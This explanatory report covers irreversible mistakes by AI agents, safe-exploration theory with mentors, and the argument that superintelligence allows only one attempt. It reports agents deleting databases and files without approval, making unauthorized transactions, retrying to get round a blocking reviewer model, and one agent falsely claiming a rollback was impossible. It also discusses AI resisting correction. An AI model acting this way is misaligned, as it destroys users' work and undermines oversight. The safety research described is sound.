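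Agents have been much worse at undoing their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to reverse its own changes after a long session without touching the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.01 for doing this perfectly, though it scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.18, and GPT-5.5, which was trained on this skill, scored 0.52. The files mix the agent's work with the user's, so the agent has to remember or work out who wrote what. Restoring a snapshot taken before the session wouldn't solve this, since it would also delete the user's new work.

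GPT-5.6 Sol also deleted things nobody had asked it to. OpenAI found that it went beyond the user's intentions more often than GPT-5.5, partly because it was more persistent, and that it tended to assume it could do anything not clearly forbidden. In the replayed coding sessions, it more often took actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low but advised users to supervise long sessions. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar comparison.

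### Asking first

An agent that asks for permission is doing a simple version of what learning theorists call asking a mentor. OpenAI gives its agents a *confirmation policy*, instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval. It tested the policy's effect in simulated workplaces designed to cause mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and files that were easy to mix up. The table shows how often the agents caused each kind of harm.

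| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy eliminated destructive actions in these tests and greatly reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions. It was less effective against leaks, and made no real difference to GPT-6 Astra's. An agent might fail to ask before leaking something because it doesn't recognize the leak. Attaching the wrong file looks much like attaching the right one, whereas a purchase is easy to identify.

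Small failure rates also add up. In a separate test of whether models ask for approval before financial transactions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98. If it failed to ask before 2% of payments in ordinary use, independently each time, the chance that at least one of 50 payments went out without approval would be 64%.

A refusal works only if the agent accepts it. Codex can have a second model review risky commands and block them. In a test that began just after such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying with a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around it.

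### Three losses of data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. The agent deleted the application's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. After deleting the database, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. He would have lost the data if he had believed the agent.

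The second case happened inside OpenAI. A user told GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost. Version control couldn't restore that work because nobody had saved it there. The user's approval didn't prevent the mistake either, because it covered different machines.

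The third case became public in July 2026, when users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who had investigated a handful of reports. In most of them, the agent was trying to set up a temporary folder by changing HOME, a setting that tells programs where a user's personal files are, and deleted the real folder by mistake. This usually happened when the user had given the agent full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no second model to review its commands. The Decoder reports that two developers described their losses as irreversible, so they evidently had no usable backup.

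OpenAI's explanation confirms that such deletions happened, but it doesn't confirm every report. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that Matt Shumer, a user who complained, acknowledged turning on full access. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a list of AI incidents, also mentions the deletion of entire databases, but that claim comes from developers' reports, and Sottiaux's explanation covers only personal folders.

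Incident lists can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Five deletions in 5,000 sessions would be a good reason to stop using the product, but five in 5 million might not be. The lists also miss unreported losses, and people are less likely to report a loss if a backup worked, so we can't use the lists to estimate what share of mistakes engineers undo.

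A backup is safest where the agent can't reach it. A copy in the user's personal folder would have been lost with the originals. An agent with full access may also be able to delete a cloud backup if the password is stored on the same computer.

### Resetting a physical scene

A computer can restore a file because it can copy the file's bits exactly and write them back. Nobody can copy and restore a kitchen this way, so when a robot is learning to put plates in a rack, someone or something has to take each plate out again before the next attempt.

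These resets can take up much of the time in robot learning. Suppose an attempt takes 20 seconds and a person needs 10 seconds to put the plate back. For 1,000 attempts, the robot works for about five and a half hours, and the person spends nearly three hours moving plates. The person has to stay nearby all day, because the work comes in 10-second pieces. In a simulator, 1,000 resets take almost no time, but the simulated plates may not slip the way real ones do.

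Researchers can also train the robot to reset the scene itself. The robot learns two *policies*, or rules for choosing actions, one for putting the plate in the rack and another for taking it out, and alternates between them. It can also use the second policy to estimate whether it could recover from its next action, and stop in time if not.

The robot has to learn the reset policy too, and it makes mistakes with both policies. If a reset works 95% of the time, people have to step in about 50 times in 1,000 attempts instead of every time. But the chance of getting through 100 resets without help is only 0.6%, so the robot still can't practice unattended overnight. Even a successful reset may leave a plate a centimeter to the left of where it started. That can be useful, because a robot that has practiced from many starting positions is less likely to fail when a plate is slightly out of place.

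No policy can reset a scene after the robot has broken a plate. But a laboratory can keep a box of identical plates, and a new one works just as well for training. Replacing the plate is compensation, which works when a replacement exists, someone can deliver it, and the object mattered only for its function. It doesn't work for a family heirloom, or for a part on a space probe that nobody can visit.

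Injuries are harder to undo because the body has to do most of the repair itself. A surgeon can set a broken bone, but the patient still needs weeks to recover and may never regain full strength. Money can pay for treatment and lost wages without restoring the body to its earlier state.

Disclosed information is hard to take back for a different reason. The original is undamaged, but undoing the leak would mean finding every copy and making everyone who had read it forget. The best remedy is often to make the information useless. A bank can do this by canceling a leaked card number, but a hospital can't do the same for a leaked diagnosis.

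## Can an agent learn safely where some mistakes are permanent?

Nobody can undo a leaked diagnosis or a fatal injury, so an agent has to avoid such mistakes the first time. This is difficult for an agent that learns by trial and error, because it may have to take an action to discover that it is disastrous. Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, have proved that no algorithm can always learn safely by trial and error alone. They have also proved that safe learning is possible under certain conditions, for example if the agent can ask someone who already knows what is dangerous.

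### Why learners keep returning to bad options

Suppose an agent plays two slot machines. One pays $1 on 60% of plays and the other on 40%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it tries each machine three times and then sticks with the winner, it may pick the worse one. The better machine loses three times in a row 6.4% of the time, and an agent that gave up on it would earn an average of 20 cents less per play forever. Standard learning algorithms therefore keep returning to every option, though less often as the evidence builds up.

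*Regret* is the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy it could have followed:

regret over T rounds = best policy's expected total reward − agent's expected total reward

Theorists usually say that an agent has learned its environment if its average regret per round falls toward zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per round and its total regret equals the square root of T. After 100 rounds its regret is 10, or 10% of the most it could have earned. After a million rounds its regret is 1,000, or 0.1%.

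An agent can meet this standard despite making any number of mistakes, as long as they become rare enough and each does limited damage. Some mistakes do unlimited damage because they reduce the agent's reward in every later round. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a *trap* as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. A trap permanently lowers the reward an agent can get, unlike a dead end, which rules out a goal. The loss per round can be small. For example, a job that pays 0.9 per round is a trap if the agent gave up one that paid 1 and can never go back.

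### Two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers that look identical. One gives a reward of 1 every round and the other always gives 0. Pulling either lever permanently disconnects the other.

Without that last rule, the agent could pull one lever, see what it paid and switch if necessary, so it would never lose more than 1. With the rule, suppose the agent pulls the left lever with probability p. Over T rounds, its expected loss is (1 − p) × T if the left lever is the good one, and p × T if the right one is. If both cases are equally likely, the average loss is

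½ × (1 − p) × T + ½ × p × T = T/2

Since p cancels out, every way of choosing loses 500 on average over 1,000 rounds. Waiting only adds to the loss, because a round without a pull yields no reward. This quantifies the loss in the adversary argument about the two locked doors.

A hint that was right 90% of the time would reduce the agent's expected loss to T/10, but the loss would still grow in proportion to time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits a similar example to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It concludes that general environments aren't learnable, because no reinforcement learning algorithm can guarantee that average regret falls to zero in all of them.

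### Assuming that no mistake is permanent

Most theorists avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. They usually work with a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states, the actions, the probability of each next state and the rewards. One approach is to assume that the process is *communicating*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. Another is to reset the agent to its starting state at regular intervals.

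Under these assumptions, *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) presents an algorithm whose regret grows only with the logarithm of time, so it roughly doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. No reasonable algorithm can do better in the long run. The paper leaves open what happens without the communicating assumption.

A third approach is to ignore past mistakes and judge the agent only on whether it does as well as possible from its current position. By this standard, an agent that has pulled the wrong lever is performing perfectly, because no agent could earn more than 0 from there.

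An algorithm that relies on these assumptions can do badly when they are false. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to learn a broad enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Designers have these algorithms repeat trials to protect against bad luck, but if the environment has traps, repetition makes falling into one almost certain.

### Agents that try everything

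*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a version of this for agents that meet the more forgiving standard, asymptotic optimality. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from its current position.

The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything again and again:

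1. Suppose the agent gives up on some course of action after 10 tries.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical up to that point but gives the maximum reward forever after the 11th try.
3. The agent has seen the same things in both worlds, so it gives up in the second one too and misses the reward.
4. It therefore isn't optimal in the second world. To meet the standard in every world, it has to try the 11th time, and the same reasoning applies after 11 tries, 12 tries and so on.

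Suppose that one course of action destroys the agent 1% of the time. The agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. If the opportunity keeps coming up, the agent is certain to destroy itself eventually. It can avoid this only if the opportunity disappears, for instance because the agent has ended up somewhere it can do very little, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it *incapacitated*. The same holds for any other event the agent could cause, including harm to people.

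The theorem assumes that the agent isn't already receiving nearly the maximum reward forever, since it would then have no reason to look for anything better. It also concerns unlimited time and doesn't predict how soon the disaster will happen.

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and so accepted a tiny chance of missing something wonderful.

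A Bayesian agent, which weighs every possibility by its probability, can make the same decision. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. The agent discounts rewards by 10% per round. At the start, trying the uncertain action has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe one, so the agent should try it. If it tries again in round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops. It avoids further losses but may miss the better action forever.

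### Good goals don't make exploration safe

These results hold even if the rewards measure exactly what people care about, because the agent still has to find out which actions produce those rewards. In the two-lever example, even a benevolent agent pulls the wrong lever half the time.

Exploration can do harm even when it is the right decision. Suppose a medical system's only goal is to cure its patients. The usual treatment cures 80% of them, and a new one is equally likely to cure 90% or 60%. The system expects 10,000 more patients and tests the new treatment on 50 of them. If the new treatment is worse, about 10 patients who would have recovered on the usual one will not. If it is better, the system can cure almost 1,000 more people by using it for everyone. The test is worth running, even though it has a 50% chance of harming patients.

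If a hospital tests a new treatment on 10 of its 10,000 patients, any harm to those 10 may be irreversible, but the hospital can keep everyone else on the old treatment. Testing all 10,000 at once would leave no one to benefit from what the hospital learned. The danger of an experiment therefore depends on how much it puts at risk at once, as well as on whether its effects are reversible.

Better goals can also reduce the danger by giving the agent a reason to be careful. An agent that cares about its patients will look for a safer experiment if it suspects a risk, but it can't do this for a risk it is unaware of.

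### Prior knowledge and caution

If an agent knows in advance which actions are dangerous, it can explore the others freely. SafeRTS, the planner described earlier, needed its user to tell it which states were safe. But designers can't list every danger in a complicated environment.

An agent that lacks this knowledge may still be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has already learned a task in familiar conditions. In each round, the agent can either abstain, for a reward that is always 0, or carry out the task, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit.

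An agent can learn safely if its reward changes gradually as conditions become less familiar. Suppose a delivery drone receives a reward of 1 for a flight in calm air, and the reward falls by at most 0.1 for each additional kilometer per hour of wind. Its first flight in a 15 km/h wind can lose at most 0.5, but a flight in a 200 km/h wind could lose 19. The drone should explore mild winds, stop flying in any that turn out badly, and stay on the ground in extreme ones. It can explore a wider range of winds if it has more flights ahead in which to make up for a loss.

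Liaw and Plaut prove that an algorithm of this kind brings average regret to zero if each round's conditions are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. They also prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that acts in the first round whatever the conditions can have infinite expected regret if extreme conditions are common enough.

Caution doesn't help if every situation is far from familiar. If the drone's base has only hurricanes, the drone can stay on the ground forever, learning nothing and losing all the benefit of flying, or it can take off and risk an enormous loss. The approach also requires that abstaining be safe, and a surgeon can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

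### Asking an advisor

An agent can learn which actions are safe from someone who knows, without trying the dangerous ones. In the two-lever example, the agent reduces its regret to zero with one question to a person who knows which lever is good.

Kosoy calls this *delegative reinforcement learning*. In each round, the agent can act for itself or delegate the action to an advisor and watch what happens. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The algorithm works as follows:

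1. It picks a hypothesis at random, giving more probable ones a better chance, and finds the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
2. Before taking an action, it checks all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities after every round and discards any hypothesis that becomes too unlikely.
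4. After a fixed number of rounds, it picks a hypothesis again.

The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state. Even an advisor that chooses at random among safe actions is enough, and the agent can learn to do much better than this advisor by working out which safe actions yield the most reward.

Under these conditions, both average regret and the rate of delegation fall toward zero as the agent's planning horizon grows. If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the upper bound on total regret is about 1,000 times larger and the number of delegations is about 10 times larger.

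The main weakness is that the list of hypotheses must be finite and include the true one. Doubling the length of the list roughly triples the upper limit on regret. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, but a robot on a real street may never see exactly the same scene twice.

### Why small risks multiply

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) removes the need for a list of hypotheses about the environment. The paper defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, provided none has happened yet.

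These payoffs have to be multiplied to give the overall chance of survival. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round seems to be doing well, since its average is almost perfect. But over 1,000 rounds its chance of avoiding catastrophe is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The usual standard for learning is therefore too weak. Suppose an agent's risk per round is 1 divided by the square root of the number of rounds. This risk falls toward zero as runs get longer, but in a run of 10,000 rounds it is still 1% per round, and the agent has almost no chance of surviving them all. To keep the total risk to 1%, the risk per round would have to be about one in a million.

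Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total regret, not just the average, to approach zero. The agent can ask a mentor what to do in the current situation, and its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

### Asking constantly or failing

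A mentor's answers would be of little use if they applied only to the exact situation in which the agent asked. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation works almost as well in a similar one. The risk of reusing the advice grows by at most a fixed amount for each unit of difference between the situations.

The first theorem shows that, even with this assumption, an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows if the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls to zero. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor would certainly avoid one.

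The proof relies on many small, hidden dangers spread across the possible situations. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. A separate coin toss for each section decides which, so an answer about one section gives no information about the next. The risk is zero at the edges of a section and rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, so nearby situations have similar risks.

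Now suppose that an agent faces a million rounds and asks 1,000 questions:

- The questions cover at most 1,000 sections, so the agent has to guess in at least 90% of them.
- It guesses wrong in half of those, or in about 450,000 rounds.
- Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000.
- The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The proof makes the sections narrower as the number of rounds grows, so that the agent's questions always leave most of them uncovered.

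Under the theorem, an agent that asks once every 100 rounds still counts as asking constantly, because the rate never falls to zero. The theorem also describes the worst case, in which the safe action follows no pattern that the agent could learn.

### When questions can become rare

The second theorem assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows. That class must be simple enough to learn, and Plaut and colleagues give two ways to meet this condition.

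The first uses *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Suppose each rule in the class tells a doctor to operate on any spot larger than some fixed size. For a single spot, some rules say to operate and others don't. For two spots of different sizes, no rule operates on the smaller but leaves the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. The theorem requires a finite VC dimension and situations spread out enough that an adversary can't concentrate them at the hardest points.

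The second uses *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary could force even the best learner to make. If this number is finite, the adversary can choose any situations.

The algorithm combines ordinary learning with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight. In a small, random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
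2. In other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and sees what action that policy recommends.
3. It looks for a similar situation in which the mentor recommended the same action. If it finds one, it acts. If not, it asks.

The first step limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the third limits the harm from each one. The table shows how these quantities change with the number of rounds if a single number describes each situation. It omits constants and logarithms, so only the trends are meaningful.

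| Rounds | Mistakes | Risk per mistake | Total added risk | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10% | 32% |
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3% |

As runs get longer, the number of mistakes goes up, but the risk of each one falls faster, so the total risk approaches zero. This happens because the designer sets a stricter definition of "similar" for longer runs. Within a single run, the total risk never goes down.

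The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent can have about the same chance and still have no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for it.

### Earning rewards in an irreversible world

An agent could avoid every catastrophe and still accomplish nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. The agent gets one run, with no resets, in a Markov decision process with an unlimited number of states, some of which it may never be able to leave.

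Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state. If the mentor pulls the good lever and the agent pulls the bad one, the agent's regret grows for the rest of the run, so the measure includes the lasting effects of past mistakes.

The proof splits regret into two parts. One is the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached. The other is the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches. If the agent can avoid catastrophe under the earlier theorem's conditions, both parts stay small enough for average regret to approach zero, and the rate at which the agent asks questions also approaches zero.

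This result assumes that the mentor is always available, answers before the agent acts, and follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The policy may be far from optimal, but the agent is then guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor. Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor, but the advisor must never enter a trap.

The result also assumes that if the agent uses the mentor's advice from one state in a similar one, the probabilities of what happens next will be similar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3-millimeter spot and a 3.1-millimeter spot on X-rays, which probably indicate similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimeters, a useful measure of similarity would have to treat the two spots as very different. The agent doesn't need to know how this measure works, but it must find the distance to the nearest familiar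 state without error. No current method for detecting unfamiliar situations is perfect.

The number of questions can also be enormous, because the agent needs answers that cover the space of possible situations. The table shows the limit from the proof, again without constants and logarithms. The 2025 algorithm asks less often than the earlier one, in exchange for a slightly higher risk.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of rounds with a question, over 1 million rounds | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 10% |
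|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

A camera image contains far more than 100 numbers, so the guarantee has no practical value for a robot that treats every pixel separately. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for use, but they expect that starting with recorded examples would greatly reduce the number of questions. The theorem does show that an agent can learn safely without resets if it has a good mentor and can reliably recognize what is unfamiliar.

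### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a mentor with a different kind of caution. Their agent takes the most probable of its world models and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

Suppose the agent gives three models probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and its designer has set its pessimism to 95%. It considers the first two models, since the first alone doesn't reach 95%. A new action is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, while a familiar action is worth 0.6 in both. An agent that maximized its average reward would choose the new action. The pessimistic agent compares the actions' worst-case values, 0.1 and 0.6, and chooses the familiar action.

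An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets the mentor act and learns from the result. It does this more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the agent would in its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less often. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never cause a given kind of event that has never happened before, even if the designers didn't think to forbid it, although the mentor might still cause one.

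The same caution applies to good events that have never happened before, such as the first cure for a disease. The agent also needs a correct model among those it considers, and the calculations are impractical in general. A practical system could therefore only approximate the ideal the theorem describes.

### Do language models explore?

Language models learn much of what they know without acting. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that people have written, including a great deal about their mistakes. It can learn that a chemical is poisonous without poisoning anyone. This is a form of prior knowledge, although the text can be wrong and doesn't cover everything.

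In later stages of training, models also learn by trial and error, mostly on tasks that developers can reset. *PivotOPD* (2026) trains agents in a simulated household by replaying tasks from the point where something went wrong. In one example, an agent has picked up a tomato instead of an egg. The original model puts the tomato in the microwave and never finds the egg, while the trained model sets the tomato aside and takes the egg. Across 72 such mistakes, the trained model recovered about nine times as often as the original. All of these mistakes were recoverable, so the results don't show whether an agent would avoid a permanent one.

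*MENTOR* (2026) also trains models by letting them fail, using math and programming problems. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model receives no reward and has nothing to learn from, so the system gives it hints and lets it try again. Plaut's mentors have to help before the agent acts, but MENTOR's hints can come after a failure because the model can retry the same problem.

Since developers can reset these tasks, the models can make mistakes about as freely as a prover can. The theorem about agents that try everything doesn't apply directly to language models, because nobody requires them to become optimal in every possible environment. In ordinary use, a language model doesn't need to keep repeating a bad action to confirm it is still bad.

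Agents do explore in smaller ways, such as running an unfamiliar command to see what it does. Some also keep lessons from one task to the next. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested this on 185 tasks that agents had previously failed. Agents that recorded lessons solved 18.9% of the tasks in all three later encounters, compared with 9.7% for agents that simply retried. Both could make up to two full attempts at each encounter, but an agent working on a live system may not get a second attempt. The safety of such learning depends on where it takes place, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that even a test environment may not be isolated.

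For current language models, acting confidently in an unfamiliar situation may be a bigger problem than deliberate exploration. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, wasn't experimenting when it deleted the wrong virtual machines.

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that training can't prevent all permanent mistakes, because it can't cover every situation an agent will meet. A robot that has learned to make coffee on an empty counter may later find a vase in the way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase matters. Developers can add vases to the training, but the robot will keep encountering new objects and situations.

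The agent therefore has to recognize when it is unsure. This can be difficult even in a simple video game like CoinRun. An agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to reach it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Plaut and his colleagues then let the agent hand control to a mentor when it seemed unsure. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods was to ask with a fixed probability at each step. This works because an agent that has gone the wrong way takes longer, so it is more likely to ask, but it wouldn't help if going the wrong way did immediate harm.

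The evidence for language models is more encouraging. Plaut and his colleagues gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each assigned to its chosen answer. The chat models' probabilities were poor estimates of how often they were right. But the probabilities were generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and this difference was clearer in more capable models. A model that assigned 90% to its right answers and 80% to its wrong ones would be overconfident, but a developer could still have it ask for help whenever the probability fell below 85%.

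In another experiment, 12 models acting as agents received instructions on when to quit a risky task. Over 144 simulated tasks, average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. No prompt mentioned safety without also mentioning quitting, so part of the improvement may have come from the reminder to be careful. Quitting also helps only if the agent can stop safely.

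Asking for help, like the confirmation policies in OpenAI's products, depends on the agent's cooperation. The agents in the theorems ask whenever their algorithm requires it, but Plaut acknowledges that a system with harmful goals would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. He wants developers to train agents to be unsure of their objectives, so that the agents have a reason to ask what people want. This training has to work before an agent acquires harmful goals, because afterward it would have a reason to resist correction.

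## Why do some argue that humanity gets only one chance with superintelligent AI?

Like Plaut, Yudkowsky warns that it may be impossible to correct an AI that has harmful goals. If the AI can also kill everyone, nobody will be left to try again, so people have to get the first such AI right. Building it would be a *critical try*, an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt.

### The argument step by step

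Yudkowsky set out the idea in *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers he published in June 2022. He and Soares developed it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He returned to it in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Together, the three texts make this argument:

1. Companies will at some point build AI that could kill everyone if it tried.
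2. If that AI has the wrong goals, it may do so, and then nobody can try again.
3. The methods for giving AI the right goals therefore have to work the first time people depend on them in an AI this powerful.
4. Until then, people can test these methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone.
5. The tests teach people something but not enough, because the dangerous case differs too much from the safe ones and nobody understands well how these systems think.
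6. Engineers almost never succeed at the first attempt when they try something so new and poorly understood.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's, everyone will die. They want an international treaty to stop all research that could lead to such AI.

The first four steps are enough to show that humanity has only one chance, but that chance could still be a good one. Yudkowsky also needs the last two steps to show that humanity would probably fail. Most of the dispute is about whether safe tests can teach people enough.

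The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides history into Before and After the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone. Developers have to align an AI Before, while it is too weak to kill them or resist their efforts. The AI then has to keep behaving well After, in conditions that the developers could never fully test.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky thinks that if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. Unlike a theorem prover, humanity can't go back and try again this way.

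Yudkowsky argues that people can make many small mistakes with AI and still have only one chance to survive superintelligence. He compares the problem to starting a shoe company, whose founders can redesign their shoe many times but usually get only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out. He complains that people often mistake his argument for a more extreme one. He doesn't claim that an AI would take over instantly, that every error would be fatal, or that people should ignore experiments and rely on pure theory.

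### Viking 1 and the broken repair channel

*Irretrievability* relies heavily on three historical failures. The first it describes is the loss of Viking 1, a lander that NASA launched to Mars in 1975. Nobody could repair it in person, so its engineers designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, they sent an update to keep its aging battery from running too low. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

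Yudkowsky's lesson is that a system for correcting mistakes can itself break, and nobody can then use it to fix the fault. AI developers hope to correct mistakes by retraining an AI or shutting it down. If a mistake took away that ability, they would be in the same position as the Viking engineers.

The example supports this lesson well, but it is weak evidence about first attempts, because Viking 1 had already worked on Mars for six years and NASA had therefore succeeded the first time. The comparison also understates one danger of AI. The lander had no reason to avoid contact with Earth, while an AI with the wrong goals might try to stop its developers from changing them.

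Engineers can also protect a repair channel if they foresee the problem. Some network routers return to their old settings unless someone confirms the new ones within a few minutes. A similar safeguard might have saved Viking 1, though Yudkowsky could reply that it might fail too.

### Mars Observer and the limits of testing

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992, after eight years of work and at a cost of $813 million. It lost contact with the probe 330 days later, three days before the probe was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors slowly leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted.

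NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in a vacuum chamber and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. But no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky uses the probe's loss to show that even excellent preparation may not be enough. He expects AI developers to do worse, because they understand their systems far less well than NASA understood fuel and valves.

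A single loss can't show how often such projects fail, however, and Viking 1 was also a new probe on a new mission. In the discussion below *Irretrievability*, a former aerospace engineer gives rough figures for cubesats, very small satellites that universities and companies build from standard parts. About half of those launched up to 2009 never made contact or failed within days. Later builders learned from earlier flights and could buy parts that had already worked in space, which helped lower the failure rate to about 20%.

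The engineer is much more pessimistic about a talented, well-funded team that doesn't think seriously about what could go wrong. He would give such a team a 0.3% chance of landing a probe on Mars or the moon in one attempt. A team's chances on a first attempt therefore depend heavily on how hard the task is and how carefully the team prepares.

### The Maginot Line and ignored warnings

In 1929, France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts meant to hold off a German attack while the French army moved into position. The line had gaps, including one at the Ardennes forest. French planners thought an invading army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forest. In May 1940, German troops attacked through the Ardennes before France could respond, and Germany won.

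Yudkowsky argues that even if AI becomes dangerous gradually, people would not necessarily have time to adjust. He compares this to the German invasion of France in 1940. The invasion was gradual in that battalions crossed the border one after another, but France still had no time to build new forts. It fought many battles but had only one chance to win the campaign, and its experience of World War I had made it confident about the wrong things.

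One commenter points out that Germany also had only one chance, and its plan worked, so having only one chance can't explain why France lost. In a contest between two sides, the weaker side is more likely to win a single round than a best-of-five series.

France also had a warning from safe trials. Yudkowsky mentions that some French war games had correctly suggested that Germany might be able to come through the Ardennes, but officials ignored the results. Another commenter describes something similar at Chernobyl, where a Soviet nuclear reactor exploded in 1986. At least two people had calculated in classified reports how a reactor of that type could explode, but the authorities considered a technical fix too expensive. They relied instead on written instructions to keep operators away from the dangerous conditions, and the control room didn't display one of the figures the operators needed.

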